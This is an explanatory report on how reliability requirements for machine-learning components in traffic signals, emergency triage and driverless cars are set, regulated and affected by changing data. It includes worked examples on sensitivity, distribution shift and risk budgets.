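# Reliability requirements for machine learning in traffic control, medical triage and autonomous driving under changing data

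## What the three systems do and how their data change

A safety requirement is a checkable limit on how often, or under which conditions, a part of a system may fail. Engineers have long written such limits for brakes, relays and ordinary software. Limits for machine learning are harder to write because developers fit a learned component's behaviour to data instead of specifying it, and the component works to the extent that later data resemble the data they used. Adaptive traffic signals, emergency triage and driverless cars all depend on such components, and their data change after release, for example when a city rebuilds streets, a flu season starts or human drivers adjust to driverless cars.

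### Traffic signals

An adaptive signal system uses live measurements to set the lights at many junctions. *Trustworthy AI for Intelligent Traffic Systems (ITS)*, a white paper that the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS wrote with Huawei after an expert meeting in 2021, describes how such a system works. Cameras film each junction, and a neural network finds the vehicles in the video, sorts them by type and traces their paths. Other algorithms forecast the traffic and choose signal timings for the whole network, trading off throughput, delay, stops and queue length. A controller at each junction receives the timings and blocks any pattern that would give green to conflicting movements.

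A failure in the learned part of a traffic signal system should not cause a collision by giving conflicting directions a green light at once. More likely, it keeps a side street on red too long, for example because the network missed half the queue in low sun. This delays drivers and ambulances, and Fraunhofer IKS also lists crashes and emissions as possible consequences. Operators can spot a jam within minutes, but it looks much the same on a traffic map whether the cause is a bad forecast or heavy Friday traffic. Establishing a small rise in crashes could take years of records.

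### Emergency triage

Triage means sorting arriving patients by urgency, often on a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, describe a tool in use at three US emergency departments; several of them work for its maker. The inputs are age, sex, mode of arrival, vital signs, main complaint and known medical problems. The model estimates the probability of critical care (death in hospital or admission to intensive care), of emergency surgery, and of admission to hospital. The tool then compares these probabilities with thresholds to recommend a level. A high enough risk of critical care or surgery gives level 1 or 2; otherwise, the probability of admission determines whether the level is 3, 4 or 5. The nurse gets the recommendation within seconds, with a short explanation, and can overrule it.

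Undertriage means rating a seriously ill patient as less urgent than they are, and overtriage is the reverse. *Leveraging Machine Learning to Identify Subgroups of Misclassified Patients* measures undertriage as death or admission to intensive care within 24 hours after a rating of 3, 4 or 5, and overtriage as going home after a rating of 1 or 2. According to *Development and internal validation of triage-stage prediction models for short-term critical outcomes*, undertriage may delay the recognition of a patient who needs close monitoring, while overtriage may add to crowding. Crowding harms the other patients in the waiting room.

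When a patient is triaged, nobody yet knows whether the rating is right. In the Brazilian hospital records used in *Accuracy of emergency department triage using the Emergency Severity Index*, the treating physician entered a second rating at the end of the visit, knowing by then what had happened to the patient, and the researchers treated that rating as correct. The label delay is the time between making a prediction and learning whether it was correct. For triage, it is hours at best, and a full day under the 24-hour definition.

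### Driverless cars

Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, divide driving software into perception (what is around the car), planning (where to go next) and control (steering and braking along the planned path). Learned models can handle perception and planning, while conventional algorithms can handle control. The vehicle's designers specify an operational design domain, which is the set of places, weather, times and traffic in which the vehicle is meant to drive.

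Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, uses one large model as the basis for its driving software, the simulator that tests it and the "critic" that evaluates it, according to the company's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025). A company text copied into the forum thread *AI driver learns in simulated environments* describes the model's parts. One part fuses camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) data into objects. Another uses camera images to handle rare and complicated scenes. A decoder then predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car.

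Waymo (2026) describes a separate onboard layer that monitors every proposed trajectory, and calls it independent. Its independence may be limited because the layer is also AI-based. Two models with similar training data can miss the same unusual object. In the forum text, the decoder that generates the trajectories also generates signals for validating them.

In autonomous driving, a failure might be an undetected cyclist, a wrong prediction of what a pedestrian will do, or a path that leaves too little room. Any harm falls on people in and around the car, often within seconds. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, says that a car cannot hit refresh after an error. A crash becomes known at once, but if a cyclist brakes in time to avoid one, the car's misjudgement may be recorded only in its logs.

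### Reliable components and safe systems

Reliability concerns how often a component does its job, while safety concerns harm. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines risk as the combination of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and considers a system safe when its risk is below what society tolerates in that setting. Designers then try to divide the tolerable risk among the components.

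A system can be safe even when one of its components is unreliable. Suppose the vehicle detector at a junction misses one car in ten. The controller still blocks conflicting green lights, and if every approach also gets a guaranteed minimum green time, a missed car usually just waits longer.

Traffic-control software can set the right speed limit every time while a stopped car remains in moving traffic. Britain's smart motorways illustrate this risk, although their software was not developed through machine learning. The software adjusts speed limits to the traffic on roads where every lane carries vehicles. Fraunhofer IKS reports that a trial found better overall road safety, but the government still paused the rollout over concerns that included the distance between emergency refuge areas and the time it took to respond to a breakdown in a live lane.

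### Counting failures

If 50 of 1,000 arriving patients will need critical care and a model puts 40 of them in level 1 or 2, its *sensitivity*, the share of true cases it identifies, is 80%. *Specificity* is the share of patients who don't need critical care that the model correctly leaves out of those two levels. If it puts 855 of the remaining 950 in level 3, 4 or 5, its specificity is 90%. Levels 1 and 2 then hold 135 patients, fewer than a third of whom need critical care.

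According to the medical blog iatroX, the share of critical-care patients assigned to level 1 or 2 rose from 78.8% to 83.1% after the introduction of the tool that Levin and colleagues describe. The second figure is the sensitivity of nurses working with the model, and the model alone could score higher or lower.

Overall accuracy, the share of all predictions that are right, is a poor substitute for sensitivity and specificity. epocrates, a clinical reference service, summarises a 2025 study by Nover and colleagues in which nurses predicted hospital admission with 64.8% sensitivity, 85.7% specificity and 81.6% accuracy. Those figures imply that about a fifth of the patients needed admission. Predicting that every patient would go home would therefore have been about 80% accurate, but would have missed every patient who needed admission.

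*Calibration* is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model gives 200 patients a 10% risk and 20 of them need critical care, it is well calibrated for that group. If 40 do, its estimates are half what they should be. A model can rank patients perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. This matters in triage because fixed thresholds turn the probabilities into triage levels. Fraunhofer IKS warns more generally that a learned component's confidence score may not match the chance that its answer is right.

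Engineers rate equipment that runs continuously by its *failures per hour*. Five failures in 10,000 hours of driving is a rate of 0.0005 per hour, or one every 2,000 hours. For a function that runs only when needed, such as an emergency stop, they use the *failure probability per demand*. Two failures in 1,000 demands is a probability of 0.002. Multiplying this probability by the number of demands per hour gives the failures per hour. With one demand every 100 hours, the emergency stop fails about once in 50,000 hours. On streets where a demand comes every 10 hours, the same software fails about once in 5,000 hours.

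The National Academies compare a 5% error rate, which is excellent on the photograph collection ImageNet, with failure rates below 10⁻⁹ for critical subsystems, and judge the gap essentially impossible to close through statistical learning alone. The comparison is a bit rough, since the 5% is a share of photographs, not of hours or demands. A camera that takes 10 pictures a second takes 36,000 an hour, and a 5% error rate would produce errors on about 1,800 of them. Most would do no harm, because the next picture corrects them. The chance of errors on ten given pictures in a row would be 0.05¹⁰, about one in ten trillion, if errors were independent, but they are not, since fog that hides a pedestrian in one picture also hides her in the next nine.

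### What can change in the data

Write X for the inputs and Y for the correct output. Their joint distribution splits into how common each input is and which output goes with it:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X)

A *distribution shift* is any difference between the data that developers built a model on and the data it now receives. In *covariate shift* P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same. In *concept drift* P(Y | X) changes, so the same input now calls for a different answer. In *prior probability shift* P(Y), the frequency of each outcome, changes while P(X | Y) stays the same.

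Authors use different names for these changes. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses "concept drift" for any change in P(X, Y). *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) does the same, and calls a change in P(Y | X) "class drift".

| | Covariate shift | Change in how common each outcome is | Concept drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signals | Winter brings more dark, wet images. A car in them is still a car. | Cargo bikes grow from 2% to 8% of vehicles and look as they did before. | After a road closure, the same vehicle counts at 5 p.m. lead to a longer queue. |
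| Triage | A care home opens nearby and older patients arrive. Risk at a given age and condition is unchanged. | An epidemic doubles the share of patients who need critical care. Their signs are the usual ones. | The hospital starts treating a condition at home, so the same signs no longer lead to admission. |
| Driverless cars | The service expands to a snowy city. | On match nights more of the people at the kerb cross. Those who cross move as they always did. | Drivers learn that robot cars yield, and cut in from positions where they used to wait. |

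Lu and colleagues mention that covariate shift is also called "virtual drift", since the correct boundary between the classes does not move. The shift can still cause errors because models are less reliable where they had little training data. The National Academies warn against trusting a model on inputs outside the coverage of its training data.

A change in P(Y) is harder to handle because it can also change P(Y | X), as *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes. Suppose 60% of critical patients and 10% of other patients have a certain combination of signs. When 5% of arrivals are critical, a patient with those signs has a 24% chance of being critical. When 10% are critical, the chance rises to 40%, but a model fitted at the 5% rate still gives 24%.

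Bayes' theorem supplies a correction, which *Shift Happens* (2021) calls the Prior Probability Adjuster. It multiplies each predicted probability by the new frequency of that outcome divided by the old one, then rescales the results to add up to 1. For the patient above, 0.24 × 2 gives 0.48 and 0.76 × (0.90 ÷ 0.95) gives 0.72. Dividing 0.48 by their sum, 1.20, gives the correct 40%. The correction requires the new frequency, which in triage comes from labels that arrive late. Concept drift has no such general formula, since the new relation has to come from new evidence.

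Monitoring sensitivity does not reveal this kind of shift. In the example of 1,000 patients, sensitivity stays at 80% when the number of critical patients rises from 50 to 100, but the model misses 20 of them instead of 10.

### Gradual, seasonal and sudden change

Any of these shifts can come quickly or slowly. A closed bridge, a new camera or the shutdown of a neighbouring emergency department changes the data overnight. Seasonal changes, such as school holidays, winter infections and low sun in November, recur. Webb and colleagues treat them as cyclical drift and point out that a fixed period makes them predictable, so a developer with a few full years of data can prepare for them. If engineers adapt a model to a one-day event such as a city marathon and don't restore the old version afterwards, the model performs worse the next day.

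Gradual change is the easiest to miss, and Webb and colleagues' definition helps explain why. Drift is gradual if the distribution moves by no more than a chosen amount over every window of a chosen length, but the definition does not limit the total change. Suppose a triage model's sensitivity starts at 80% and falls by half a percentage point a month. A hospital with 50 critical patients a month can measure sensitivity only with a standard error of nearly 6 points, so it cannot distinguish the monthly loss from noise. After two years, the loss has grown to 12 points. Comparing each month with the one before would probably never reveal it, but comparing with the figures from the time of release could, if the hospital kept them and pooled enough months.

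An average can also hide subconcept drift, which is Webb and colleagues' term for a change in P(Y | X) that affects only some inputs. A sharp drop in performance for a small group of patients barely changes the average.

### What a test result covers

Developers commonly collect one body of data, train on part of it and test on the rest. Kuwajima and colleagues point out that the test data therefore come from the same source as the training data, and that their relation to the data in operation is unknown or assumed. The difference between development data and operational data can also grow after development ends. Mathematical bounds on the error of a learned model exist, but the National Academies caution that they rest on assumptions that do not hold in practice.

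Kuwajima and colleagues propose specifying the test data first, based on the conditions in which the system will run. Their driving example assumes 40% fine days, 30% fine nights, 20% rainy days and 10% rainy nights, and sets a separate performance target for each. This kind of list is called an operational profile, and it describes how often each situation occurs in actual use.

Suppose a pedestrian detector misses 1% of pedestrians on fine days, 3% on fine nights, 3% on rainy days and 10% on rainy nights, and 2.9% overall in the city where it was tested. In a wetter, darker city with 20% fine days, 30% fine nights, 20% rainy days and 30% rainy nights, the same detector misses 4.7%. A larger test with the original mix of conditions would measure the 2.9% more precisely, but that figure would still understate the miss rate in the new city. The miss rates for each condition still apply, provided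 that conditions such as rainy nights look the same in both cities.

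## What laws and regulators demand

Laws on driverless cars, traffic signals and triage software rarely limit error rates, so a pedestrian detector that misses 2.9% of pedestrians in one city and 4.7% in another exceeds no legal limit in either. Most of these laws require developers to look for hazards, collect evidence and monitor the system after release. The rules for cars usually also include a comparison with human drivers.

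### The UN rules for driverless cars

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum in Geneva that writes vehicle rules for dozens of countries adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, reports that delegates approved identical requirements in two votes. One vote adopted UN Regulation No. 185 under a 1958 agreement with 62 parties. Once one country approves a vehicle under that agreement, manufacturers can sell it in the others without further checks. The other added Global Technical Regulation No. 26 to a 1998 agreement, whose parties do not recognise each other's approvals. The United States, China and Canada belong only to the 1998 agreement.

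Neither vote made the rules binding immediately. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave "roughly one month" until entry into force, but No. 185 is still listed as a draft in the treaty notification that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July. The parties have six months from the notification, until the end of January 2027, to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do, which would take 13 of the 62. This is unlikely, since more than half of the parties took part in the June vote and all of those agreed. If fewer than 13 object, No. 185 will be adopted and enter into force on the same day for every party that has not opted out.

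The law firm Sidley explains in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that each party decides through its own legal process how much of Global Technical Regulation No. 26 to adopt, and that the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations. A country that finds it cannot adopt the text must tell the UN forum why, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

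The UN rules require automated driving to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". The UK Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper that quotes this standard, argues that it is stricter than one based on the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. The other performance requirements are also general. Sidley lists several from the draft, none of which includes a number: the system's driving must not cause a collision, and the system must detect and respond to relevant objects and events and try to reduce the severity of unavoidable collisions.

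Manufacturers must support their claims with extensive documentation and testing. They need a safety management system, meaning regularly audited company procedures for finding and handling hazards from development through to use on the road. They also need a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for its stated use. After release, in-service monitoring collects evidence about safety in actual use. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) notes that manufacturers must report "critical and significant occurrences" to the authorities, and vehicles must record data relevant to safety. In a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair says the drafts rely more on the management system, safety case and in-service monitoring than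 on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

How a manufacturer shows that its software matches a competent and careful driver remains fairly open. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed passage for the official guidance that would let manufacturers choose and explain their method, with no approach presumed better than the others. They could show that the software matches the performance of a reference driver, such as a simulated human with a fixed reaction time, or use a list of the behaviours expected of a good driver. The forum could adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), so No. 185 may apply for a month or two before its central standard has an official explanation.

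The guidance may also leave manufacturers considerable freedom after release. Another proposed amendment on GlobalAutoRegs would require them to analyse every reported occurrence, but would let them close a case without carrying out all the corrective actions they had identified.

### The EU's figure of one death in ten million hours

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets EU approval rules for driverless vehicles in predefined areas and on predefined routes, and for automated valet parking. A manufacturer must show that its vehicle is free of unreasonable risk, which the regulation defines as a higher overall risk for occupants and other road users than a manually driven vehicle poses in comparable services and situations within the operational design domain.

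The manufacturer also defines the acceptance criteria for the remaining risk, taking into account accident data where available, the performance of competently and carefully driven vehicles, and the state of the art. The EU's figure of 10⁻⁷ comes from a footnote to this provision. The Commission cites accident data on buses, coaches, trucks and cars there, and suggests that manufacturers could consider a criterion of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours. Manufacturers may use another metric if they show that it leads to an absence of unreasonable risk. The figure covers deaths caused by the whole system, so it is not a failure rate for a camera or a neural network.

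Even if 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour were a binding limit, it would be difficult to enforce. EU law lets manufacturers register up to 1,500 driverless vehicles of a type per year under its small-series scheme. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles, each running 12 hours a day, would operate for about 6.6 million hours a year. At the limit, it would cause 0.66 deaths a year on average. A fleet twice as dangerous would cause 1.3, but would still have a 27% chance of a year without any deaths, assuming that fatal crashes are independent.

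The regulation is more exact about particular traffic scenarios. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at no more than 5 km/h, or a cyclist at no more than 15 km/h. If something hides the person from view, the vehicle must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. When another road user cuts in, the vehicle must avoid a collision if the time left before impact is longer than

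T = v ÷ (2β) + ρ + τ ÷ 2

Here v is the closing speed, β the maximum braking, ρ the time before emergency braking starts and τ the time the brakes need to reach full force. For a car closing at 60 km/h (16.7 metres per second), with β = 6 m/s², ρ = 0.1 seconds and τ = 0.3 seconds, T is 1.64 seconds. A bus with standing passengers can brake less sharply, at 2.4 m/s², and T rises to 3.63 seconds. The duty to avoid a collision applies only if the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before cutting in, but it holds in all environmental conditions, including rain.

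Testers can check these limits on a track, but the limits specify only what the vehicle must do in a scenario, not how often it may fail. A vehicle that fails to stop for one pedestrian in 500 would have a 98% chance of passing ten independent test runs.

After approval, the manufacturer remains responsible for the driving system's safety over its lifetime. It must have processes to deal with worn sensors and new traffic scenarios, and a system for reporting in-service data. If the manufacturer uses assumptions that differ from the listed scenario parameters, it must support them with monitoring data.

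*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026 as a step towards lifting the cap of 1,500 for valet parking. Valet systems may drive no faster than 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in their path. Their operating manual must include a process for assessing planned changes to the area where they operate. The amendment does not change the definition of unreasonable risk or the 10⁻⁷ footnote.

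### Britain, China and the United States

In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a self-driving vehicle to drive to an acceptably safe standard and with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic rules. A statement of safety principles will explain these phrases in more detail, and ministers must consult it when they authorise a vehicle. Under the Act, the principles must aim for a level of safety equal to or higher than that of careful and competent human drivers. In its draft of the principles, the Department for Transport chose a level equal to that of these drivers. It argues that a higher standard has no agreed definition, would add to the UN requirements and would delay vehicles that could prevent crashes.

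The draft describes careful and competent driving through behaviours such as controlling the vehicle, anticipating hazards and adapting to road conditions. The department believes that if each vehicle shows these behaviours, the fleet as a whole will be as safe as careful and competent drivers. This reasoning is weak when conditions change after the test, because a car that anticipated hazards well in summer may not do so in fog. The Act also requires the Secretary of State to assess the performance of Britain's self-driving fleet every year, which will provide a check after the test. The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) expects the principles to go before Parliament in 2027.

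China's new rules for autonomous vehicles take effect on 1 July 2027. They cover both robotaxis and cars that need a human backup driver, according to The Straits Times' *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles*. Manufacturers will have to tell buyers about the limitations of automated systems and ensure that the systems can match the safety of human drivers. China's delegate told a UN meeting in January 2026 that the national rules built on the draft global regulation and added more detailed provisions, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

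The United States has no federal safety standard specifically for automated driving. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles to the general federal standards, so no authority approves a model before sale. Federal law also requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective. Sidley contrasts this with the UN text, which lets each manufacturer argue that its system is free from unreasonable risk.

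Federal regulators oversee automated driving systems mainly after release. An NHTSA order requires crash reports, and the agency treats these systems as motor vehicle equipment, so manufacturers must identify safety defects and recall affected vehicles. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance. According to a paper on GlobalAutoRegs, the agency opened a consultation on 31 July 2026 that will run for at least a year, and the updated guidance may include chapters on safety cases and in-service monitoring.

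### Traffic signals and triage under the EU AI Act

Annex III of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 lists high-risk uses of AI, including systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of road traffic and systems for triaging emergency patients.

A model that times traffic signals may or may not qualify as a safety component. The Act, as adopted in 2024, defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. Since the junction controller blocks conflicting green lights, a city could argue that the model affects only delay. Yet a badly timed signal can cause a queue to back up onto a fast road. A system that detects stopped cars on a motorway and closes the lane would more clearly be a safety component.

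Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, but it sets no figure. The developer declares the accuracy level and the metrics in the instructions for use. If a triage developer declares a sensitivity of 83%, a hospital can compare its own results with that figure, but the Act does not require other products to reach it. Article 15 also requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to limit the risk that biased outputs become new training data. This could happen in triage if nurses follow the model's ratings and the model later learns from those ratings.

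Article 72 requires the developer to have a plan for monitoring the system after sale. The developer must collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime, partly from the hospitals or cities that use it, to check whether it still meets the Act's requirements. In practice, the developer must look for the effects of distribution shift. A developer who finds that a system no longer conforms must correct, disable or withdraw it. The Act does not specify how many cases to check, how often to check them, or how much accuracy a system can lose before its accuracy is no longer appropriate.

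These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. *The National Law Review* reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

Driverless cars mostly fall outside the Act's direct duties. The road-traffic entry in Annex III covers traffic management but not vehicles. For vehicles that need EU type approval, the Act leaves the technical requirements to vehicle law. But it requires the Commission to take the requirements for high-risk AI into account when writing new vehicle rules, so those rules could still include a version of Article 15.

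### Triage software as a medical device

Triage software may also fall under medical-device law. In the United States, federal law exempts some software that supports clinical decisions. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. In January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on the exemption, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, and became more lenient towards some software that gives a single recommendation instead of several options. Time pressure still counts against an exemption, because a clinician in a hurry may not be able to check the reasoning.

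Levin and colleagues describe a tool that gives nurses a short explanation of its output. Whether a nurse can really review the basis for that output depends on what the explanation contains and how many patients are waiting. If a tool counts as a device and needs FDA review before sale, its maker must supply evidence that it is safe and effective for its intended use. No single sensitivity requirement applies to all triage products.

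Once a device is on sale, its maker must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. A gradual loss of sensitivity might lead to few such reports, because staff would have to connect a patient's decline with a rating given hours earlier. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in actual use. It said changes in clinical practice, patient demographics, data inputs and healthcare infrastructure could affect performance, and asked what should trigger a response. The request was not a proposed rule and created no duty.

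EU medical device law classifies decision-support software by the harm a wrong decision could cause. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration in a person's health, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Undertriage can lead to any of these outcomes, so a triage tool that counts as a device may well fall into the upper classes. Its maker must show that the benefits outweigh the risks and that the device performs as intended, and must collect data on it after sale. As under Article 15, the maker itself states the level of performance.

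### Processes, human comparisons and error rates

| System and rule | Required performance | Number | After approval or release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars, UN No. 185 | At least that of a competent and careful driver | None | Audits, monitoring, reports of occurrences |
| Driverless cars, EU 2022/1426 | No more risk than comparable manual driving | Indicative 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, plus scenario limits | Lifetime safety processes, in-service reports |
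| Driverless cars, Great Britain (draft principles) | That of careful and competent drivers | None | Annual assessment of the fleet |
| Driverless cars, US federal rules | No level specific to automated driving | None | Crash reports, recalls |
| Traffic safety components and triage, EU AI Act | "Appropriate" accuracy and robustness | Declared by the developer | Monitoring plan, correction or withdrawal |
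| Triage software that counts as a device, US and EU | Safe and effective for its intended use | No common figure | Incident reports; in the EU also continuing surveillance |

There are good reasons to leave out error rates. A single limit can look more exact than it is. If the law allowed 3% of pedestrians to be missed, the same detector would pass in one of the two cities and fail in the other. A limit for each condition would be fairer, but regulators would have to know in advance which conditions matter. A small fleet also cannot show whether it meets a very low limit. A safety case at least lets manufacturers use other evidence, such as simulations and near misses, and explain its weaknesses.

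Critics reply that a duty without a threshold is hard to enforce. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a companion paper with the same main title, summarises 80 responses to a British call for evidence. Some respondents found the "absence of unreasonable risk" too vague to put into practice. Others objected that the approach relied too heavily on manufacturers' safety cases, or saw no practical, evidence-backed way to compare software with human drivers at scale. Several wanted the principles to set clear thresholds.

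Comparing driverless cars with careful and competent human drivers is difficult because crash statistics cover all drivers, with no separate record for the careful and competent ones. Suppose drivers cause 2 injury crashes per million miles, and drunk, speeding or distracted drivers account for 40% of them. The others then cause 1.2 crashes per million miles of total traffic. If the reckless group drives 10% of the miles, the careful drivers' own rate is 1.2 ÷ 0.9, or 1.33 per million miles. If it drives 25%, their rate is 1.2 ÷ 0.75, or 1.6. A driverless fleet with 1.5 crashes per million miles would meet the second standard but not the first, even though the two differ only in the share of miles attributed to reckless drivers.

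The Department for Transport cites Waymo's own peer-reviewed research, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human driver. The department takes this as a sign that current fleets do better than the average human driver, which is an easier test than the one it proposes. It also cautions that the findings come from a single operator outside Britain.

The lack of a legal performance threshold matters more when data change. If a triage model slowly loses sensitivity, its developer can follow the monitoring plan and record the whole decline, but the law doesn't specify when the hospital must stop using the model. A hospital or city can set a threshold in its contract by naming the metric, the minimum value and the number of cases used to measure it.

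For cars, some respondents to the British call for evidence suggested assessing the quality of design and testing before approval, then comparing vehicles with human drivers once enough in-service data exist. The European Commission is looking at indicators that could give earlier warnings than crash counts. In a paper for the UN working group, summarised on GlobalAutoRegs, it reports tests on driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The best indicator for telling crashes from normal driving was the distance to the vehicle ahead, which scored 0.883. This means it rated a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Because crashes are rare, most alarms based on distance alone would still be false. The data also come from human drivers, and robotaxis may keep different distances,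 so regulators would need to test the indicator on automated fleets before making it a legal limit.

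## Turning tolerable harm into a requirement on the model

The law rarely sets an error rate for a learned component, so developers have to derive one. They name the hazard, set a tolerable rate of harm, divide that rate among the possible causes and allow for the harm that other safeguards prevent. The result is the limit on the model's error rate. The calculation uses figures about streets and patients as well as software, so the limit can become wrong when the data change, even if the model stays the same.

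### From deaths per hour to missed pedestrians

For a driverless car, one hazard is hitting a pedestrian it should have avoided. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe the method behind a BMW system that drives in motorway traffic jams while the driver looks away. They define each hazard by the vehicle's behaviour and leave the cause open at this stage, because a coding error, a hardware fault and a wrong classification can all cause the same false braking.

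*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) lists several ways to justify a tolerable rate of harm, including accident statistics, the limits for comparable established systems and the feasibility of reducing the risk further. BMW's system has to cause fewer injuries of each severity than human drivers do, with an extra safety factor. In an invented example, Werling and colleagues assume that manual driving causes 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in a billion hours, or a combined rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Restricting a system to easier roads can make this limit stricter, because human drivers also crash less there.

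The example below starts from 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, the EU's indicative figure. The other numbers are assumptions:

- Pedestrians whom the car fails to detect may account for 10% of the deaths, or 10⁻⁸ per hour.
- The car has one encounter an hour in which it must react to a pedestrian.
- A lidar detector misses 1 in 1,000 of the pedestrians whom the camera model has missed.
- If both miss a pedestrian, the chance of death is 0.1.

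The deaths per hour from this cause are then

encounters per hour × P(camera misses) × P(lidar misses, given that the camera missed) × P(death, given that both missed)

Setting this equal to the budget gives 10⁻⁸ = 1 × p × 0.001 × 0.1, so p = 10⁻⁴. The camera model may miss at most 1 pedestrian in 10,000. In a city centre with ten encounters an hour, the limit would be 1 in 100,000.

The 10% share is a judgement. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) suggests allotting between a tenth and a half of the acceptable risk to all perception errors combined, and calls for public debate on the figure.

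Werling and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a stopped vehicle that partly blocks the lane. They assume that the car meets one such situation every 50 hours, that it will certainly collide if it does not react, and that a collision has a 10% chance of causing a death. To stay within a limit of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, the system can fail in at most 5 × 10⁻⁷ of these situations. Showing this directly would take about two million trials without a failure, so they divide the task among camera, radar and lidar.

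Designers can also accept a risk or remove a function instead of tightening the limit on the software. Werling and colleagues accept the risk of a tree falling just in front of the car, which they put at 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ severe injuries per hour, and don't require the system to react. In another example, they advise removing automatic lane changes because the function would need an unrealistically low failure rate.

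### When safeguards fail together

The lidar's assumed miss rate is the least certain number in the pedestrian example. If fog raises it from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 of the pedestrians the camera missed, the expected rate rises to 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. While the fog lasts, missed pedestrians alone account for the car's entire risk budget.

Fog would probably affect the camera as well. If the camera then misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000, the rate in fog is 10⁻⁶ deaths per hour. With fog in 5% of driving hours, the average over all hours is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, six times the allotted share. The developer could exclude fog from the operational design domain, but the car would have to recognise fog reliably. The National Academies warn that a machine learning system used to detect when the car has left the domain makes errors of its own.

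Werling and colleagues give an example in which three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 of 1,000 pedestrians. If the car brakes whenever at least two sensors detect someone, and the errors are independent, the estimated failure probability is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Testing the complete system to reach the same estimate would take about 100 times as much data. But radar and lidar can both have difficulty separating a stationary object from its background, so Werling and colleagues estimate sensor performance separately for each scenario.

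Gottschalk and colleagues tested whether neural networks make independent errors on small images, such as handwritten characters. Even when the networks had different training data, designs and starting weights, their errors had a correlation close to 0.6. For two detectors with equal, low miss rates, this means that each misses about 60% of what the other misses. If 60% replaces 1 in 1,000 in the pedestrian example, the camera can miss only about 1 person in 6 million. The 60% is probably too pessimistic for a camera and a lidar, since giving the networks different simulated sensors reduced the correlation. The errors were still not independent, so a developer needs evidence from joint tests before claiming 1 in 1,000.

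### Missed patients per day

In triage, the hazard is that a seriously ill patient is assigned to level 3, 4 or 5 and has to wait. Suppose a hospital has 200 arrivals a day, 20 of them high-acuity (needing urgent care). If its clinicians tolerate one missed high-acuity patient a day, the miss rate can be at most 5%, so the model's sensitivity must be at least 95%. At 80% specificity, 36 of the other 180 patients get too urgent a rating.

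If high-acuity arrivals rise to 30 a day, the same 5% miss rate means 1.5 misses a day, more than the hospital agreed to tolerate. To return to one miss a day, the model would need a sensitivity of 96.7%, and lowering its thresholds to reach that would place more patients in levels 1 and 2.

Nurses are the other safeguard. If they catch half of the model's misses, the model can miss 10% and the team still meets the 5% limit. But nurses and the model use the same vital signs, so both may miss a patient who looks well. Nurses who come to trust the model may also check it less carefully.

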